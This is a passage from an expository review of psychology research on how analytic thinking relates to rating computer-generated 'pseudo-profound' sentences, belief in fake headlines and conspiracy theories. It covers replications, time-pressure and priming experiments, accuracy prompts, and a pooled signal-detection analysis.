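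The sentences came from two websites. Wisdom of Chopra shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling writer on alternative medicine, and the New Age Bullshit Generator uses a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its creator. Both sites arrange the words into grammatical sentences, which suggests that someone meant to say something. Readers can see at once that "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" is nonsense, though it contains the same words as the first example.

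### Who finds the sentences profound

In the first of four studies, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada read ten of these sentences. The instructions said only that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked the students to think about what each might mean. They then rated each one from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". Only 18% of the students had an average below 2, while 27% had an average above 3.

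Students with higher scores on a seven-item CRT rated the statements as less profound. The correlation was −.33, about as strong as the one between CRT scores and discernment in the first American headline survey (.27). Vocabulary scores had a correlation of −.37 with the ratings, so knowledge may matter too. Someone who knows precisely what "abstract" and "transforms" mean can more easily notice that the words don't fit together. Numeracy had a correlation of only −.13, but this is weak evidence that the CRT result has little to do with arithmetic, because the numeracy test had just three questions and was unreliable. A nine-question version in the second study had a correlation of −.25.

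The students who gave higher ratings also tended to be more religious and more willing to accept statements such as "A rock lives for a long time" as literally true. Pennycook and colleagues call this willingness ontological confusion because it mixes up different kinds of things, in this case the living and the lifeless.

The participants in the other three studies were American adults from Mechanical Turk. Instead of the CRT, they answered questions about common errors of judgment, such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. Like the CRT problems, each question has a tempting wrong answer. Among the 187 participants in the second study, those who scored higher on these questions tended to give the meaningless sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −.34). People who said they trusted their intuition tended to give higher ratings (.30). How much people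 said they enjoyed thinking was not significantly correlated with their ratings (−.13).

The second study also included ten of Chopra's real tweets, such as "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness". On average, participants rated the tweets slightly more profound than the computer's sentences (2.77 versus 2.46), and the two sets of ratings correlated at .88. Pennycook and colleagues deliberately picked vague tweets, and they caution that these do not represent Chopra's work as a whole. Still, the high correlation suggests that ratings of the computer's sentences reflect how people respond to some of what real authors publish.

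### Generosity and the sensitivity score

A high rating may mean that a reader failed to notice that a sentence is meaningless. It may also reflect a response bias, in which the reader calls most things profound. Pennycook and colleagues cite a classroom demonstration that the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. Forer gave all the students the same 13 vague statements from an astrology book, which they thought were individual personality profiles. Every student accepted at least 8 of the statements as accurate.

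The third study added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane remarks, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", to test whether participants rated all statements generously or failed to notice that some were meaningless. The 114 participants gave the meaningless statements (now including the tweets) an average of 2.72, only a third of a point below the quotations, which averaged 3.05. The mundane remarks averaged 1.44.

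Better reasoners gave lower ratings mainly to the meaningless statements, which suggests that they weren't simply harder to impress. Reasoning scores correlated at −.33 with ratings of the meaningless statements, but only −.12 with ratings of the quotations, which could easily be chance. The correlation with ratings of the mundane remarks was −.24, but this came mostly from 22 people who found at least some depth in remarks like the one about babies. Without them it was −.08. These 22 also rated the meaningless statements higher and did worse on the reasoning questions. Pennycook and colleagues think they were generous raters, though some may have been answering carelessly.

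The researchers then calculated each person's "bullshit sensitivity" by subtracting their average rating of the meaningless statements from their average rating of the quotations. Someone who gives the quotations 4 and the meaningless statements 3 scores 1, as does someone who gives them 2 and 1. A tendency to rate everything highly therefore doesn't affect the score, as long as it raises both ratings equally. Reasoning scores correlated at .23 with sensitivity.

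The fourth study, with 232 participants, gave weaker support. Better reasoners gave lower ratings to the meaningless statements (−.21), but also to the quotations (−.14), and the correlation between reasoning and sensitivity was .10, which was not significant. It rose to a significant .19 among the 134 people who did not say they knew who Chopra was. A reason to exclude the others is that familiarity with Chopra's style could help people spot the meaningless statements or make those statements more appealing. But the exclusion removes 42% of the sample, and it made much less difference to the main correlations in the second and third studies.

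### A replication with a better measure

In *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2019), Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues found a flaw in the sensitivity score. Four of the five points on the original scale mean that a statement is profound to some degree. A reader who rates every meaningless statement 2 and every quotation 5 therefore scores 3, despite having found some depth in all the nonsense. A reader who correctly rates the meaningless statements 1 and rates the quotations 2 scores only 1. Higham and colleagues showed that ratings of headlines have the same problem.

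Bainbridge and colleagues used a four-point scale instead, with two options for agreeing that a statement was profound and two for disagreeing. This let them calculate d′ and c, treating quotations as the items that people should call profound. In their first study, 140 students at the University of Melbourne judged twelve quotations and twelve meaningless statements. On average, they called 10.0 of the quotations and 7.3 of the meaningless statements profound. In the second study, 157 students at York University in Canada judged thirty of each, and on average called 23.1 of the quotations and 18.5 of the meaningless statements profound. The average d′ was 0.73 in Melbourne and 0.44 at York, so most students were poor at telling the two kinds apart.

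The table compares these results with those from 2015. The Waterloo, Melbourne and York students took the CRT, and the online samples answered the questions about errors of judgment. The last column uses the sensitivity score for the online samples and d′ for Melbourne and York.

| Sample | Reasoning and ratings of meaningless statements | Reasoning and ratings of quotations | Reasoning and telling them apart |
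|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo (279) | −.33 | | |
| Online, second study (187) | −.34 | | |
| Online, third study (114) | −.33 | −.12 | .23 |
| Online, fourth study (232) | −.21 | −.14 | .10 |
| Melbourne (140) | −.10 | −.03 | .19 |
| York (157) | −.19 | .09 | .27 |

In the four samples that rated both kinds of statement, analytic thinking had an average correlation, weighted by sample size, of about −.20 with profundity ratings for the meaningless statements and −.06 with those for the quotations. Its average correlation with the ability to tell the two apart was about .18. Better reasoners are therefore somewhat better at telling them apart, and general doubt doesn't explain all of the difference. In both student samples where Bainbridge and colleagues measured response bias, its correlation with CRT scores was between −.05 and .05.

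In Melbourne, the −.10 for meaningless statements was not significant, and the more reflective students had a higher d′ mainly because they called more of the quotations profound. The more reflective students at York mainly called fewer of the meaningless statements profound, which is closer to what people mean by seeing through nonsense.

The right answers are also less clear than with headlines. A headline saying that a court removed the president can be checked, but whether "A wet person does not fear the rain" is profound is partly a matter of taste, and a careful reader could reasonably find it trite. A low d′ in these studies can therefore mean that someone was fooled by nonsense or that they don't care for motivational quotations.

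FORRT's record of *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the work by Bainbridge and colleagues as the only replication, with a "mixed" outcome. That rating is based on a line in the abstract about apophenia, the tendency to see patterns where there are none. Melbourne students who believed in the paranormal were worse at telling the statements apart. At York, believers told them apart about as well as other participants did, but were more inclined to call statements profound. The results for the CRT were more consistent, at least for telling the statements apart.

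Many other researchers have used the 2015 scale or a version of it. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, by Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, combined 46 experiments in meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies. The experiments had more than 13,600 participants, mostly from Canada and the United States, according to *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025). Cognitive reflection had the strongest negative correlation with ratings of meaningless statements, and verbal and arithmetic ability had somewhat weaker ones. The average correlation for the three samples in the table that took the CRT is −.24, which gives a rough idea of the size.

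The pooled result makes it very unlikely that the original correlation arose by chance. It is weaker evidence of why the correlation exists, because it covers only ratings of the meaningless statements, which partly reflect how generously people rate statements in general. One of the most robust findings in the same analysis was that people who saw depth in the meaningless statements also saw it in motivational quotations.

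### Whether the sentences are really meaningless

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that a random sentence can still give a reader real insight. Dalton tried one of the sentences, "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", on a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. The friend was impressed, asked who had said it, and still enjoyed thinking about it after learning that a computer had generated it. Dalton also offered a Buddhist interpretation, in which "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them.

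On this view, the researchers decided in advance that the sentences were meaningless and then faulted people for finding meaning in them. Dalton compared the sentences to Zen koans, riddles such as the one about the sound of one hand clapping, which are meant to change how a person thinks and may take days or months of contemplation. Dalton also suggested that people who gave high ratings might have a more Eastern way of thinking. However, Dalton got nothing from one sentence, about gaining access to the "quantum soup."

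Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, replied that Frankfurt's definition depends on how someone produces a statement, not on what meaning readers find in it. They had expected people to find meaning in the random sentences and wanted to learn who does so most. They added that people on average rated the human-written quotations as more profound, so the random sentences were not equally good sources of meaning.

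Defining bullshit by where it came from justifies using the word for these sentences, but weakens the claim that rating them highly is a mistake. A reader who doesn't know a sentence's origin can find a sensible meaning in it without misunderstanding the words. The reader would be wrong only to assume that an author put the meaning there. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective people may also find meanings in such sentences, but realise that they supplied them themselves.

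They also tested Dalton's idea. If high ratings came from insight, the link with poor reasoning should be weakest for the sentences in which it is easiest to find meaning. Using the second study's data, they compared the five sentences with the highest average ratings to the five with the lowest. The correlation with reasoning scores was −.36 for the first group and −.23 for the second, the opposite of what Dalton's argument seemed to imply. However, the highest-rated sentences may be the ones that fool people most easily rather than the ones with the most meaning to find. Participants also rated the sentences quickly, whereas Dalton's claim was about what happens when people think about a sentence for much longer.

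### Asking people to explain themselves

Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang had people think for longer in three studies, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*. In the first, 136 people from the United States and Canada rated five meaningless statements and five motivational quotations. They then wrote down, in as much detail as they could, what each statement meant and why they had rated it as they did, and rated it again.

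The second study repeated this with 143 people and had another 138 judge how true real scientific statements and nonsense written in scientific language were. In the third study, two groups of 130 and 112 people judged the accuracy of real and fake politically neutral headlines. People found the meaningless statements less profound after writing their explanations, but explaining had no effect on belief in the scientific nonsense or the fake news.

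Thinking more made people less impressed by profound-sounding sentences. This fits poorly with Dalton's argument, although writing a justification for a survey is very different from contemplating a koan. The results are also more direct evidence about deliberation than the correlations are, because the same people judged the same items before and after thinking about them.

Littrell explains the difference by saying that reflection helps only when people already know something about the subject, or when a claim's wording makes them suspicious. This makes sense given what a person has to do to explain each kind of item. To explain "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity", from the 2015 set, a reader has to say in other words what it would mean for health to give reality to creativity. Any English speaker can try this and notice that they are failing.

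Unlike these statements, a fake headline has a clear meaning. A reader can easily explain what it would mean for Iceland to pay immigrants to marry Icelandic women, but explaining the claim doesn't show whether it is true. To judge that, the reader has to know something about Iceland or notice that the story is far-fetched.

Scientific nonsense is harder for this account to explain. It may be as empty as the profound-sounding sentences, so if explaining a sentence exposed emptiness in general, it should have worked here too. It probably didn't because most people can't explain real physics either. When they can't make sense of a sentence about quantum fields, they can reasonably blame their own ignorance. In the 2015 paper, Pennycook and colleagues suggested that analytic people are more likely to treat a failure to find meaning as a possible fault in the statement. With technical language,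 that conclusion is sensible only if the reader knows something about the field.

The findings about sources fit this explanation, since people who can't evaluate a claim themselves have little to judge it by except who made it. Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to authorities, such as famous scientists for scientific statements and mainstream outlets for headlines. According to Kara-Yakoubian, Littrell found that scientific nonsense and fake news attributed to authorities were sometimes nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source, even after people had reflected.

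There are other possible explanations. The researchers asked how profound the meaningless statements were, but how true or accurate the other items were. People who have to justify their answers may lower a high rating of profundity more readily than they change a factual judgment. The samples were also fairly small. A before-and-after comparison with 112 to 138 people can usually detect an average change of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the researchers could have missed a weaker effect on headlines or scientific nonsense.

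Asking physicists and people without physics training to explain nonsense about quantum fields would help to decide between these possibilities. If knowledge matters, as in Littrell's explanation, the physicists should find the nonsense less convincing afterwards, while the others should not. If the difference comes from the question that the researchers asked, the physicists should change their minds no more than the others.

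## Experiments that make people think more or less

To learn whether deliberation itself improves judgment, researchers have to change how much people deliberate and see whether their answers change. They have used deadlines and memory tasks to make people think less, and word puzzles, hard-to-read fonts and reminders about accuracy to try to make them think more. Making people think less has proved much easier, and the best evidence that deliberation helps comes from experiments that gave people too little time for it.

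### Answering the same question twice

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used a two-response design, in which people judged each headline twice. Participants first memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. With the pattern still in mind, they read a headline and had 7 seconds to say whether it described a real event accurately. They then saw the same headline again, without the dots or the deadline, and gave a final answer. Deliberation takes time and attention, so the deadline and the dots should interfere with it much more than with intuition, and any change between the two answers should show what deliberation adds.

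The plan was for 600 people to answer twice and for a comparison group of 400 to judge each headline once, with no time limit. 1,012 people from Mechanical Turk actually took part. Each saw 16 political headlines, four for each combination of true or false and Democratic or Republican. Another 623 people had already done a preliminary study with politically neutral headlines, for a total of 1,635.

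In this design, the classical account predicts that readers will believe false headlines less in their second answers, and the motivated account predicts that they will be more biased towards their own side.

Bago and colleagues analysed the odds of accepting a headline, which are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". Their main result is that the change from first to second answers differed between true and false headlines (interaction b = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52). Because b is on a logarithmic scale, the odds of accepting a true headline, relative to the odds of accepting a false one, were 1.43 times as high in the second answers as in the first. Almost all of the improvement came from false headlines, as the coefficients imply that the odds of accepting one fell by about a third, while the odds for a true one hardly moved. Someone who accepted 30% of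 false headlines at first would accept about 23% in their second answers.

People favoured their own side as much in their considered answers as in their hurried ones. The interaction between political concordance and response was 0.004, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17. Even at the ends of that interval, thinking would have shifted the odds in favour of one side by less than 20%, so any growth in bias of the kind the motivated account predicts is probably small. The experiment also found no evidence that thinking reduces the bias, which agrees with Gawronski's reading of the surveys.

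In this design, seeing the same headline again may hint to people that their first answer was wrong. The comparison group answered only once, so it had no such hint, and it was also better at telling true from false than people answering under pressure (b = 0.34). Pressure increased belief in false headlines of both political leanings. It also reduced belief in true headlines that favoured the other side, so people with time to think were more willing to accept unwelcome truths, which is the opposite of what the motivated account predicts. Bago and colleagues had not planned the comparison between groups in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than the main result.

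The comparison group, who never had to hurry, also did better in some respects than people giving their second answers. With neutral headlines, second answers closed only about 60% of the gap between hurried answers and the comparison group's. With political headlines, second answers fell short in a similar way when the story favoured the other side, but not when it favoured the reader's own. People seem to stay partly attached to an answer once they have given it. If so, the two-response design understates how much thinking would help someone who had not yet answered.

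### Whether people had time to read

The deadline may have limited reading as well as thinking. Bago and colleagues set it at 7 seconds because that was the average reading time in a test with 104 people, so many participants would have needed longer just to finish the headline. Only 4.1% of first answers missed the deadline, but slow readers can meet a deadline by skimming. Someone who skims the story about Iceland might learn that the country pays immigrants but miss the oddest part, that they have to marry Icelandic women. The second presentation then gave people another chance to read the headline as well as to think about it.

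The experiment shows that a hurried look makes people more credulous, but it can't show how much of this comes from thinking less and how much from taking in less of the headline. First and second answers differed mainly for false headlines. Guessing by people who hadn't read the headlines wouldn't explain this, because it should harm judgments of true and false headlines alike. But people who skim and say "yes" to anything that sounds like news would produce this pattern.

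Researchers could separate the two by letting people read at their own pace and starting the clock only when they finish, though people probably begin to judge a headline while still reading it. Another approach is to use the deadline and the memory task separately, as two later experiments together do, since only the deadline cuts reading short.

### Time pressure alone

Sultan and colleagues used a deadline without a memory task. They analysed answers from 760 American Democrats and Republicans, who each judged 32 headlines and earned 5 pence for every correct answer. Half had 6 seconds per headline and half had no limit. In a pilot study without a limit, people typically took 6.9 seconds to read a headline and answer, so the deadline was less than a second shorter than the typical response time.

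Accuracy was 72.7% without the deadline and 69.6% with it, a difference of about one headline in 32. Discrimination ability (d′) fell from 1.44 to 1.17. This drop of 0.27 is small in absolute terms, but nearly as large as the 0.30 difference between people one standard deviation above the average CRT score and people one standard deviation below it.

Both groups had about the same response bias towards "false", and people under time pressure made more mistakes about both true and false headlines. In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, by contrast, people's second answers were both more accurate and more sceptical than their first. Both experiments therefore suggest that more time helps people tell true headlines from false ones, but the results differ on whether it also makes them more suspicious. The headlines, the payment and the absence of the dot task could each explain this difference.

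Partisan bias was the same with and without the deadline, as Bago and colleagues had found. One result does support the motivated account. Among people with no time limit, the bias was somewhat stronger in those with higher CRT scores, with an estimated effect of about 0.27 at one standard deviation above the average score and 0.16 at one standard deviation below. This pattern was not detectable under time pressure, as one would expect if careful thinkers need time to defend their side. The evidence is weak, however, because the interval for the group with no time limit only just excluded zero, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Batailler and colleagues had looked for the same pattern without finding it.

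People were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and this tendency was slightly stronger without the deadline. Sultan and colleagues suggest that a familiar headline feels easy to read, that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth, and that time pressure disrupts this feeling of ease.

In this experiment, people with high CRT scores had about as large an advantage under time pressure as without it. If they had done better only because they stopped to think about each headline, a deadline should have removed much of that advantage. Bago and colleagues also found that high scorers did better in their hurried first answers, although the advantage grew in their second answers. High scorers seem to have better first impressions, perhaps because they know more or have thought about similar claims before. A good part of the correlation in the surveys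 therefore probably has little to do with how much people thought about the headlines during the survey.

### A memory task alone

Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, used a memory task without a deadline. In their experiment, 634 people at five Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, judged 32 headlines about COVID-19. For half of the headlines, they had to remember a five-digit number while judging. For the other half, they recalled the number before judging the headline, so they no longer had to keep it in mind.

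Remembering the number and judging headlines did interfere with each other. People recalled an average of 4.2 of the five digits when they had to judge a headline before recall, compared with 4.9 when they didn't, and they took 8.7 seconds per headline with the number in mind, compared with 8.0 without it. But their judgments were almost unchanged. They accepted 9.2% of the false headlines with the number in mind and 8.4% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and d′ was 2.76 and 2.78, respectively. Response bias did not change either.

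These participants could read each headline to the end, but the headlines were too easy to establish whether deadlines do harm by cutting reading short. A d′ of about 2.8 is twice what Sultan and colleagues found after removing headlines that nearly everyone got right. In Chile, participants saw eight false headlines in each condition and wrongly accepted fewer than one on average, so they had little room to improve. Puebla and colleagues warn that the result may reflect this ceiling and does not prove that mental load is harmless.

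Two other features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. The students took part in late 2023 and had been hearing claims about masks and vaccines for more than three years, so many could probably answer from memory. They were also free to slow down, and did so when they had a number to remember, which may have made up for the distraction. A better test would use a harder memory task and unfamiliar headlines that people get wrong fairly often.

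### Priming people to think

It is harder to make people think more than to make them think less. Researchers can tell people to think more, but people may then guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Some psychologists therefore turned to priming, which means showing people words or images that bring an idea to mind, in the hope that it will influence what they do next.

The best-known example is a paper by Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) in *Science*. In one experiment, 57 students looked at pictures of a statue, either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient Greek discus thrower, and then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among those who saw *The Thinker* and 62 among those who saw the discus thrower, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. Other experiments in the paper used word puzzles and a hard-to-read font.

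Swami, Voracek and colleagues (2014), in *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, used word puzzles and a hard-to-read font, both borrowed from earlier experiments. In the puzzles, participants made a phrase from four of five jumbled words, ten times. For half of the participants, five of the ten sets contained a word to do with thinking: "analyse", "reason", "ponder", "think" or "rational". In the font experiments, some participants read the questionnaire in ordinary black type and others in a grey script that imitates brush strokes. The harder text is meant to make people work harder and so think more analytically.

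The table shows average belief in conspiracy theories afterwards. Higher numbers mean stronger belief.

| Method and participants | What people rated | Control group | Primed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, 112 students | Fifteen well-known theories (1 to 9) | 3.20 | 2.63 |
| Font, 189 students | The same theories (1 to 9) | 3.25 | 2.66 |
| Font, 140 Londoners | General conspiracy beliefs (1 to 5) | 2.90 | 2.56 |
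| Font, the same Londoners | Theories about the 2005 London bombings (1 to 9) | 3.13 | 2.70 |

The two groups of students in each experiment had hardly differed when they rated the same theories four or five weeks earlier. Afterwards they differed by about a third to a half of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for an intervention as small as a few jumbled sentences or a hard-to-read font.

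Swami and colleagues checked that the methods made people think by asking how many of each kind of animal Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. In a pilot study, 31% of those who had done the puzzles with thinking words noticed the error, compared with 8% of those given the ordinary puzzles. In the London sample, the figures were 35% with the difficult font and 12% with the ordinary one.

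There were reasons for caution from the start. The samples were small, and the main tests in the three experiments gave p-values between .014 and .046, all just below the usual threshold of .05. Experiments large enough to detect a real effect reliably usually produce some much lower p-values. Every statement in the questionnaires also favoured a conspiracy, so a person who had become readier to reject any statement, like Ben, who doubts true and false headlines alike, would have got a lower score. Swami and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule this out. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* adds that earlier experiments of this kind may have lacked suitable control conditions, or that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

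Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović (2024), in *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, repeated the word-puzzle experiment with 302 people and the London font experiment with 488. Their study was a Registered Report, which means the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before anyone knew the results. Their samples gave them a 95% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. Neither method made people think more analytically or reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. The entry *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* in FORRT's online atlas lists no other replication.

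The experiment with the statues also failed to replicate. Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated it with 941 people from three American colleges and Mechanical Turk, using the original pictures and instructions, which Gervais helped them match. People who saw *The Thinker* believed in God very slightly more than the others (by 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.25). Inattention could also produce a null result, so the researchers included a gambling question that reliably produces a known effect, and they found that effect here.

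Sanchez and colleagues also collected evidence on whether the methods in the *Science* paper make people think at all. The original checks used about 40 people each and found large improvements in reasoning. Much larger studies by other researchers later found differences in CRT scores of −0.04 standard deviations for *The Thinker* (247 people), 0.03 for the word puzzles (846 people) and −0.01 for the difficult font (7,367 people). The estimate for the difficult font is precise enough to rule out any useful effect on the test.

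The original result was also implausibly large. Across many studies, the correlation between analytic thinking and religious belief is about −.18. Even if analytic thinking caused the whole correlation, making people one standard deviation more analytic would reduce their belief by only 0.18 standard deviations. A few pictures of a statue would have had to make people more than three standard deviations more analytic to produce the drop of 0.59 that Gervais and Norenzayan reported.

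Sanchez and colleagues mention two experiments on religious belief that did find an effect, a replication of the word-puzzle experiment with Turkish students and a similar study. The failed experiments don't show that thinking leaves beliefs unchanged, because the primes may not have made people think.

### Reminders about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are a more direct approach. Pennycook and several colleagues thought that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy at the time, so a single question might be enough to remind them. In an experiment they published in 2020, some participants first rated the accuracy of one headline unrelated to COVID-19. All participants then saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19 and said how likely they would be to share each one. The prompt seemed to work, since the difference between willingness to share true and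 false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with it and 0.05 without it.

Roozenbeek et al. (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, repeated the experiment for a large replication project. They replaced some outdated headlines with new ones that the original team supplied and approved. The project's rules required a first sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters of the original size. With 701 people, the prompt had no detectable effect (p = .67). The rules then required a second round, which added 882 people, and the pooled sample of 1,583 showed an effect about half the size of the original (p = .017). The prompt widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.015 on a scale of willingness to share from 0 to 1.

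Testing the data twice makes a false positive more likely, and Roozenbeek et al. did not correct for this. A simple correction would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .025. The main result still meets that threshold, but a simpler comparison of the two groups' averages (p = .044) does not. In a Bayesian version of that comparison, the data are only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt works as they are if it doesn't, which is very weak evidence.

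The prompt's effect is also unclear. The original team predicted that it would make people less willing to share false headlines, but it made them more willing to share true ones. In the replication, people became less willing to share false headlines and no more willing to share true ones. Both patterns improve sharing discernment, the difference between willingness to share true and false items, but only the second would reduce the spread of falsehoods.

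The original team responded by pooling its own experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the result as a small overall improvement in sharing discernment that did not appear in every study. The effect was stronger when people got several prompts in quick succession. The statement also reports a 16-country experiment in which prompts helped in some countries, but not in those where people were more inclined to believe misinformation.

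Researchers also disagreed about whether the prompts work for American conservatives. The two camps settled part of this dispute in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, an adversarial collaboration that pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. They analysed the data in 70 ways so that no result could depend on one team's preferred method. The prompts improved the sharing discernment of Republicans and conservatives in all 70 analyses. When the prompt used a single headline, as in the 2020 experiment, the size of the effect differed between the parties.

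Some other tests have found that accuracy prompts had no effect. *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation* reports that an accuracy prompt did not make people less willing to share false posts, but a more confrontational message did. Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested prompts in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*. On their own, the prompts did not change how accurate people thought the posts were or how willing they were to share them.

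The largest tests took place on social media. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues tested advertisements reminding people to think about accuracy, in randomised trials with 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. The Twitter users saw three advertisements a day for more than a week. Among active users who had shared misinformation before, the chance of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. The trials also found a reduction on Facebook. Effects this small would be hard to detect in an ordinary experiment, which may explain some of the failures. They are still useful to a company with millions of users, because the messages are cheap and nobody has to decide which stories are false.

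These results are about sharing, however, rather than belief. In the control group of the replication, people were only 0.10 standard deviations more willing to share true headlines than false ones. But when people are asked to judge accuracy, their ratings of true and false news typically differ by more than a full standard deviation, according to the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. Most people can already tell many false stories from true ones when asked. A prompt can therefore change what they share without changing what they believe, by getting them to use a judgment they would have made anyway. Chan and colleagues measured belief and found that the prompt alone had no effect on it.

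### Less thinking and more thinking

Few of these experiments have independent evidence that they changed how much people thought. The table compares that evidence with the effects on judgment.

| Method | Evidence of a change in thinking | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline with dot pattern | Less time by design | More belief in false headlines |
| Deadline alone | Less time by design | Worse discrimination, same response bias |
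| Remembering digits | Slower answers and poorer recall | None detected, but the headlines were very easy |
| Primes (words, pictures, fonts) | Found in small early checks, but not in large later ones | Less belief at first, but mostly not in replications |
| Accuracy prompts | Not measured | Slightly better sharing, with no sign of a change in belief |

Only the deadlines clearly changed how well people judged what was true. Those experiments compared hurried people with people who thought as much as they normally would, which in the pilot study by Sultan and colleagues typically meant 6.9 seconds, including reading. They show that the last second or two of an ordinary judgment helps, but not that a minute would help more. The best evidence on longer thinking comes from the experiments in which people wrote out explanations of fake headlines, and those explanations made no difference to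 what they believed.

Paying people to be accurate may work where primes and reminders have not. According to APA, people who were paid to be as accurate as possible judged headlines better and showed less partisan bias, mainly because they accepted more true stories that went against their politics. Payment gives people a reason to be careful without telling them what to conclude. It does not eliminate bias, however, since participants in the time-pressure experiment also earned money for correct answers and still favoured their own side.

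## Pooled data: better judgment or more doubt

Careful thinkers could believe fewer false headlines because they are better at telling true headlines from false ones, because they doubt headlines in general, or both. To investigate this, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. They collected people's original answers, rather than the published averages or correlations that most meta-analyses combine, so they could analyse every experiment in the same way.

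The researchers searched three databases for work from 2004, when Facebook was founded, to November 2022, and asked other researchers for unpublished data. Of the 4,666 results, 21 articles qualified. An experiment had to show American adults both true and false headlines, one at a time, and ask whether each was true, accurate or credible. The answers had to be yes or no, or on a scale with an even number of points, so that the researchers could split it in the middle. They left out answers about sharing headlines, kept only the control groups from tests of interventions, and dropped studies whose raw data they couldn't get.

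### How the model separates the two

Overall, people correctly called 68.51% of the true headlines true and 67.24% of the false ones false. The share of false headlines they accepted was therefore 32.76%. These figures are enough for a rough calculation of discrimination ability (d′) and response bias (c), with z(H) = 0.482 and z(F) = −0.447:

d′ = 0.482 + 0.447 = 0.93

c = −½ (0.482 − 0.447) = −0.02

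So people were moderately good at telling true from false, and had almost no bias towards either answer. But this calculation treats all the answers as if one person had given them. Sultan and colleagues used a regression that allows for differences between people, headlines and experiments. It predicts whether a person will call a headline true, using the same scale as z. The coefficient for whether the headline is true gives d′. The intercept gives people's general readiness to say "true", which is c with the sign reversed.

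The researchers then let both the intercept and the coefficient for truth vary with people's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If analytic people judge better, their coefficient should be larger, and if they doubt more, their intercept should be lower. The average d′ in this model is 1.19 (interval 1.03 to 1.36). This is higher than the 0.93 from the raw percentages because mixing good and bad judges, and easy and hard headlines, pulls those percentages towards 50%.

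### Better judgment, with some extra doubt

The table shows the main results. For analytic thinking, age, education and political fit, it compares one standard deviation above average with one below. A positive change in c means a stronger leaning towards "false".

| Comparison | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| More and less analytic people | +0.66 | +0.19 |
| Older and younger people | +0.38 | +0.19 |
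| More and less educated people | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Headlines that suit the reader's politics and ones that don't | +0.10 | −0.29 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar headlines | +0.16 | −1.03 |

The changes in d′ for education, political fit and familiarity could be due to chance. It is much more certain that more analytic people both judged better (the interval for the effect on d′ is 0.52 to 0.81) and doubted more (the interval for the effect on c is 0.12 to 0.26).

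To show how much discrimination and response bias each contribute, the next table converts the estimates back into percentages for two typical readers, one a standard deviation above the average CRT score and one a standard deviation below. The middle row is hypothetical and combines the more analytic reader's better discrimination with the other reader's response bias.

| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
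|---|---|---|
| Less analytic | 69% | 36% |
| More analytic, with better discrimination only | 80% | 24% |
| More analytic, with the extra doubt as well | 74% | 19% |

The more analytic reader's belief in false headlines is 17 percentage points lower than the less analytic reader's. A better ability to tell true headlines from false ones accounts for about 12 of those points, and greater doubt accounts for the other 5. (Adding the doubt first changes the split to 10 and 7.) Without the doubt, the more analytic reader would accept 80% of true headlines instead of 74%, but 74% is still more than the less analytic reader accepts.

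The extra doubt is also the less reliable of the two findings. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's two original surveys, which included about 3,400 people in all, after splitting the four-point accuracy ratings into "true" and "false". Their results imply that CRT scores correlated with d′ at about .20 but with c at only .07, and the link with c was absent from the first survey. Hubeny and colleagues tested 274 Americans on political headlines and 222 people, mostly British, on statements about COVID-19 vaccines. CRT scores correlated with d′ at .30 and .32, and with c at .02 and −.01.

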